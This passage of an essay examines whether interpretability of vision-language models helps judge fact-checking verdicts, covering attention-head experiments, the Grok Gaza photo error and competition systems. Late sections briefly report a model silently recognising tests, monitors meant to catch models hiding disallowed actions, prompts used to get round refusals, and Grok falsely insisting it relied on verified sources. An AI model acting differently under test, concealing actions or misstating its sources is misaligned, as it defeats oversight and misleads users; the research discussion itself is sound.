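The heads found by the *Gaze Heads* method (first row) fail both tests. The last two rows are versions of the visual retrieval heads. The version that measures attention from the question clearly passes both. The version that Park and colleagues preferred, which measures attention from the answer, passes on the grid but gives mixed results on single photographs. High attention to image tokens is a poor sign that a head is needed, since the 100 heads with the most scored −0.002 on single photographs.

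Even the best sets are only partly necessary, since the model still gave the right option a probability of 0.88 without them. Their effect came from the positions of the question and the answer options. Masking them only at the last position of the prompt had no effect, which fits the text route described earlier.

The paper also redirected each set of heads to a chosen photograph in a grid, much as Gandikota and Bau did with comic panels. None of the twelve sets controlled the answer better than the random sets of heads it was compared with. The effect of a single random set ranged from −0.34 (away from the chosen photograph) to +0.84. Gandikota and Bau used only one random set, whose effect could have been anywhere in that range. These results don't directly refute their 83.1%, because they measured free descriptions of comics, and a weaker intervention might show a difference between the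 selected heads and random ones.

Heads can still have a role even if they fail a masking test. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. They used patching to find 32 gaze heads, 23 of which were among the 100 from the earlier study. Blocking these heads from the image left 88.2% of answers unchanged. Other tokens after the question's shape word had also picked up the letter, and blocking that route too left only 2.6% of answers unchanged.

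### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A head can pass several tests on one prompt and still not do what its label suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for heads that select a computation, such as addition or subtraction, in three text-only models. If a head's output carries the instruction to add, inserting that output while the model processes a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

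The clearest example comes from testing Qwen2.5-7B on questions such as what time it is three hours after a given time. Removing five selected heads divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, a fall of 1.875 in log-probability. The largest fall on other tasks was 0.486, so the heads were necessary for this task in particular. A simple probe could decode information about the task from their outputs. After removing the leading head, Quirke restored its normal output at the prompt's tokens, which reversed 82% of the loss.

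Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Since the rise also occurred when the operation stayed the same, the apparent transfer came from something the head carried about the source prompt as a whole, not from the instruction to add.

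Removing a head's output can damage a model's answers, and restoring it can repair them, even when moving that output to another prompt has little effect. This could happen if the head carries the information that the prompt is about clock times. The model would need that information for both addition and subtraction, so moving the output from one clock question to another would not change the operation. A head in Mistral-7B that mattered for questions about dates behaved much like this. Restoring its output repaired all of the damage, but moving it to a prompt with the opposite request changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001.

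No tested head passed all four checks, though the full transfer test covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task. The method can detect some portable information, since adding a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the prompt's instruction was too strong, or that several components share the computation.

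Transfer did succeed for Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, who designed each pair of runs so that every hypothesis predicted a different letter. Suppose the target prompt asks for the letter in the star, and the source prompt asks for the letter in the heart of a different picture. If a patch carries the source's answer, the model should give the source's letter. If it carries the location of the source's heart, the model should give the letter at that location in the target picture. If it carries the request for a heart or the layout of the source picture, the model should give other letters.

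| Copied from the source run at the question's shape word | Answers that followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 "binding heads" | The source's location | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads (what they look for) | The source's request | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads (what they match it against) | The source's layout | 83.1% |

Random heads from the same layers moved the answer to the source's location in at most 0.1% of cases. The researchers ranked heads on 200 pairs, chose how many to use on another 100, and reported results on 500 new pairs. They selected heads by how well transfer worked, while Quirke selected heads by how much damage removing them caused. This may be one reason the outcomes differed.

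### A protocol for a claim about comparison

Suppose a researcher claims that 20 heads in a model compare the caption with the photograph. To test this, the researcher makes two versions of the flood photograph, one where the shop sign names city A and one where it names city B, and writes a caption for each city. The researcher then gives the model all four combinations and asks whether the photograph supports the caption. For each photograph and each caption, the right answer is "yes" once and "no" once, so the model has to use both the photograph and the caption to get all four right.

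comparison effect = average margin for "yes" on matching pairs − average margin for "yes" on mismatched pairs

If the margins are 2.0 and 1.6 on the matching pairs and −1.0 and −0.6 on the mismatched ones, the effect is the difference between the two means, 1.8 − (−0.8) = 2.6. A head that shifts the model towards "no" regardless of the pair lowers all four margins equally, so the effect doesn't change.

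The researcher chooses the heads using one group of photographs and tests them on another. The first intervention replaces the heads' outputs with averages. This should shrink the comparison effect more than the same replacement does in 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and similar attention to the image. It should not change the model's answers to questions that the text alone can answer.

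Heads that only copy the lettering on the sign would also pass this test, so the second intervention moves the heads' outputs into a mismatched target run, with sign A and caption B. The two sources in the table distinguish heads that compare the sign with the caption from heads that only copy the sign.

| Source of the heads' outputs | If they carry the result of a comparison | If they carry only the sign or only the caption |
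|---|---|---|
| A matching pair about something else, such as a red car | Changes to "yes" | Stays "no" |
| The other mismatched pair, with sign B and caption A | Stays "no" | Changes to "yes" |

In the first row, the question in the source run should be whether the photograph contradicts the caption. The source run's answer is then "no", so heads that only copy the answer word can't produce the predicted "yes". The test also needs the same transfers with randomly chosen heads.

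The researcher then repeats both interventions on the same heads, with a dataset that was not used to choose them. One candidate is DGM4+, which adds 5,000 image-caption pairs to an older dataset. *MiD-VLM* (2026) uses DGM4+ to study genuine photographs with misleading captions. The researcher would need to pair its photographs and captions in the same balanced way.

If removing the heads has no effect, another route may have replaced them, so the researcher should block the likely alternatives before rejecting the claim. The decisive test, in the first row of the table, refutes the claim if copying in the heads' outputs from unrelated matching pairs changes no more answers to "yes" than copying in those of random heads, while copying in the complete hidden states at the same positions does change answers to "yes".

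## What internal evidence adds to trust in a verdict

In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms came from. Grok wrongly answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) that the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and that a photographer for their news agency, AFP, had taken the picture in Gaza City on 2 August 2025.

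Users shared Grok's answer widely, and people accused a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation by posting the photograph. When users challenged the answer, Grok replied: "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the mistake, but gave the same wrong answer the next day.

This is the flood example in reverse, because Grok took a new photograph for an old one. In both cases the verdict depends on a date and a place that the picture doesn't show, so a fact-checker would look for other copies of it. The German broadcaster DW (2025) did this with another photograph from Gaza, which Grok had said was taken in Iraq in 2014. A reverse image search led to the Associated Press, whose records gave the photographer, the place and the date, 26 July 2025.

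It is unclear why Grok answered "Yemen". It may have a strong prior, learned from older reports about starving children in Yemen. That would fit what Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP, which is that correcting a chatbot may not help because its training data stays the same. But Grok may also have found false posts in a search, perhaps including copies of its own earlier answer. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, made the same mistake when AFP tested it, which fits either explanation. Running Grok again without search results would help distinguish these explanations. Its hidden states might show whether the picture itself had suggested Yemen, but outsiders cannot access them.

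### Several searches and model calls for one verdict

Systems built for fact-checking usually search before they answer, and the search can matter as much as the model. One such system, REVEAL, came sixth in the AVerImaTeC competition at the FEVER 2026 workshop on fact-checking. *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) reports a verdict accuracy of 23.6%, about twice the organisers' baseline.

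REVEAL works in rounds. In each round, a language model writes a question about the claim, and the system looks for text or pictures that might answer it. The model also drafts an imaginary fact-check, which the system uses as a search query because real fact-checks may contain similar words. The system runs four kinds of query and gives each page it finds a combined score:

page score = sum over the queries of weight / (60 + the page's rank)

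The system gives a weight of 3 to the claim with words such as "hoax" or "fact check" added, 2 to the question, 1.5 to the claim alone and 1 to the imaginary fact-check. A page that ranks 31st for the "hoax" query and appears in no other list scores 3/91 (0.0330), slightly more than a page that ranks first for the question and appears in no other list, which scores 2/61 (0.0328). The system then re-ranks the top 500 pages by their similarity to the query, with a bonus for known fact-checking sites, and passes 15 of them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which summarises the evidence for the next round or gives a verdict. A complex claim takes about three minutes.

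These settings can push the verdict in one direction before the final model call begins. One true claim in the competition was that a boulder in Finland had stood on the rock below it for 11,000 years. REVEAL found a page that gave 11,500 years and judged the claim refuted. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva suspect that the model either penalised the small difference or reacted to words like "hoax" in the search results. Activation patching could test which it was by replacing the hidden states at the number or at those words. But one has to look at the code to learn that those words were in the prompt because the developers had given the "hoax" query the highest weight.

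A picture can also influence a verdict without passing through the image tokens of the model that gives the verdict. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, which found that pictures slightly lowered accuracy on Mocheg, also tested a system of two VLMs. The Analyzer writes an assessment of whether the picture is needed. The Verifier then gives the verdict based on this assessment, the claim, the picture and the text evidence. The table shows accuracy on Mocheg with the fact-checkers' own evidence.

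| What the Verifier gets from the Analyzer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% |
| No assessment, but the system drops pictures judged unnecessary | 57.4% |
| Only the label "necessary" or "unnecessary" | 59.9% |
| The full written assessment | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from giving the Verifier the Analyzer's assessment, not from removing pictures. If a researcher blocked the Verifier's attention to the image tokens and the verdict stayed the same, the picture could still have shaped the verdict, because the assessment might have described it in words. The assessment may also contain hints about whether the claim is true, which would help the Verifier for reasons unrelated to the picture.

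The paper also estimated how accurate verdicts could be with a perfect choice, for each claim, between text alone and text with a picture. GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 64.2% with text alone to 68.0%. This is an upper limit because it counts a claim as correct whenever any tested input gave the right verdict, even by luck.

The system by Upravitelev and colleagues, which came second in the competition, can make up to eight VLM calls for one claim: one to write a question, up to six to answer it from retrieved pictures, and one to give the verdict. Each call requires a forward pass for each token generated. Most of the experiments described so far explain only a single pass, at the position where the answer begins. Even a complete explanation of that pass would take everything in the prompt as given, including any errors from earlier calls.

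The best version of this system used Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. Replacing it with the open Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the score on the 152 development claims from 44.7% to 36.7% in the team's own evaluation, and the gap on the official leaderboard was wider (45.3% against 29.0%). A newsroom that wanted to inspect the model's hidden states would have had to use the open model and accept its lower score.

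### Right labels without enough evidence

The next table shows how much difference the competition's rule about sufficient evidence makes on the development claims, 92.8% of which are refuted.

| System | Right label | Right label with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted", without a search | 92.8% | 0% |
| Upravitelev and colleagues, with Gemini 3 Pro | 90.1% | 44.7% |
| Tariq and Kementchedjhieva | 73% | 30.3% |

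About half of the right labels in the second row came without sufficient evidence, as did well over half of those in the third. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva object that the rule hides a system's practical ability to identify misinformation, since a model may correctly debunk a claim from partial evidence. But the right-label column can't demonstrate that ability either, because a program that always answers "refuted" beats both systems on that measure. The rule's own weakness is that a language model scores the evidence by comparing it with what human annotators collected, so a different page that is just as good may not count.

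People who want internal evidence can point to this table. A system that relies on a pattern that usually holds will fail on the exceptions, such as a genuine photograph that many people wrongly call old. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, argues that methods that treat a model as a black box give limited guarantees about new situations. An outside test finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. If the model's hidden states showed that its verdicts depend on an urgent tone, developers could fix the problem before the model misjudged a true but urgent post.

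Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It has two networks that start as copies of the model. One describes a hidden state in text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt state close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test, though its output did not mention this.

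In the Gaza case, such a tool might have produced a description like "a well-known photograph from Yemen" before any search result arrived, which would suggest a prior. But the training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a description could contain a false detail that does little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

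Anthropic's interpretability team now considers this kind of work more urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that monitoring a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

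Lindsey sees this as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. The team mainly looks for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, so we can learn little from its experience about how well such monitors would catch a wrong verdict on a photograph.

The team has also moved away from focusing on explaining networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). For fact-checking, this makes a partial warning signal a more realistic hope than a full account of each verdict.

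An internal signal would be useful for judging verdicts if it identified errors that other checks had missed. To test this, researchers could fix an internal score in advance and apply it to claims about events after the model's training, using only verdicts that had passed an image-swap check and came with plausible citations. If the score identified the wrong verdicts better than the model's own confidence did, the case for internal evidence would be much stronger. If it didn't, hidden states might still help developers find the cause of an error, but they would give users no extra reason to trust a verdict.

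### Changing the picture or the claim

Researchers can also test a system from outside. They replace the picture or edit the claim, then check whether the verdict changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. Users want to know whether the verdict would have been different if the facts had been different. This test measures exactly that, so they seem not to need to know which attention heads carry the information.

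Outside tests also cover the whole system. If a tester swaps the flood photograph, the new picture goes through the image search, the ranking formula and every model call, and the tester doesn't have to understand any of them. The same test works on closed models. The descriptions with one false phrase, for example, exposed a weakness in two fake-news detectors that testers could have found from the verdicts alone.

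Some researchers already test commercial chatbots this way. *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (Chandrasekar, 2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists. The chatbots had to say whether each picture was real and give its location, date and source. A fact-checker could find this information fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search, so the questions have clear right answers and the chatbots can be compared with a realistic human standard.

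In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs whether they would reshare political news that PolitiFact had checked, presenting the same news with and without a picture. Adding a picture raised the resharing rate by 14.5% for false news and by 5.3% for true news. The researchers could detect this harmful effect without access to hidden states. But they measured willingness to reshare rather than judgments of truth, and they had to use special prompts to get around the models' refusals.

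Neither study claims that outside tests are enough on their own. The main difficulty is deciding how many tests to run, and of what kind. A system with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing 300 randomly chosen image swaps without a failure, so we can be fairly confident that a system that does so has a lower rate. But this holds only for claims like those in the test. A new kind of fake, or a new search index, could change the rate.

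When the news page alone refutes the flood caption, an unchanged verdict after other evidence is removed can be hard to interpret. Patching experiments have the same problem. Removing the page as well would solve this, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly when a system retrieves ten pieces of evidence.

Outside tests would seem sufficient if systems that passed a varied set of them stayed accurate on later events, and if inspecting the hidden states then revealed no important failures that the tests had missed. Finding a shortcut that only internal analysis could reveal would be evidence against their sufficiency. Testers could still turn that finding into a new outside test, for instance by adding and removing a logo that the system seemed to rely on. Internal analysis might therefore be most useful to them for suggesting what to test next.

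### Evidence that a person can check

A reader who can open the eight-year-old news page doesn't need to trust the system, because the page shows the flood photograph with its original date. That refutes the caption whatever happened inside the model. The page also remains valid evidence when the developer replaces the model, while researchers would have to redo any analysis of attention heads. Diesbach goes further and thinks that people should never use chatbots to verify facts, because chatbots generate content "whether true or false". In his view, a chatbot could at most suggest where to look.

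Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed professional fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work* and found that they wanted explanations they could replicate. Such an explanation would trace how the system reached its verdict, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information. A log of searches, pages and intermediate answers could meet much of this need, but a list of attention heads would not, because a journalist can't check it or quote it to readers. However, the log shows only what the system retrieved, and finding out which pages affected the verdict would require interventions on the system.

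Citations help only if readers can check them. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that Grok placed a photograph in Iraq in 2014 "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks", but gave no link or title that a reader could use to find them. A published fact-check doesn't guarantee a right answer either. The British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave it misinformation about false claims and fake content both before and after it had written about them.

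Someone who opens the cited evidence can still be misled. Given a picture said to show National Highway 44 in Jammu, REVEAL mistook generic mountain roads for that highway and supported the claim. A person in a hurry might make the same mistake. The system also chooses which pages to cite, so a reader may never learn about pages that contradict the ones cited. Sometimes the system finds no evidence that settles the claim. REVEAL looked for evidence that pictures of a hospital renovation in the Indian city of Cuttack came from just before a visit by the prime minister. It found reports of the visit but nothing about the pictures, and answered "not enough information". The right label was "refuted", but that answer seems reasonable given the evidence it had found.

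Checking also takes time, which automation is supposed to save. If fact-checkers have to repeat every search, the verdict itself is nearly redundant, though the system may still give them a valuable starting point. A warning based on the model's internals could help them decide which verdicts to check first.

An experiment with professional fact-checkers could compare these options. They would have a fixed amount of time to review verdicts, some of them wrong, on recent image-text claims. One group would get the verdicts with links to the evidence. A second group would also learn whether each verdict changed when the image was swapped and when the claim was edited. A third would get the links and a warning based on the model's hidden states. If the first group caught as many errors as the others, the links would be enough. The third group would have to catch more errors than the second to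 justify requiring access to the model's internals. The researchers should also count the correct verdicts each group rejects, because a warning that makes people distrust genuine photographs could repeat the harm that Grok did in the Gaza case.
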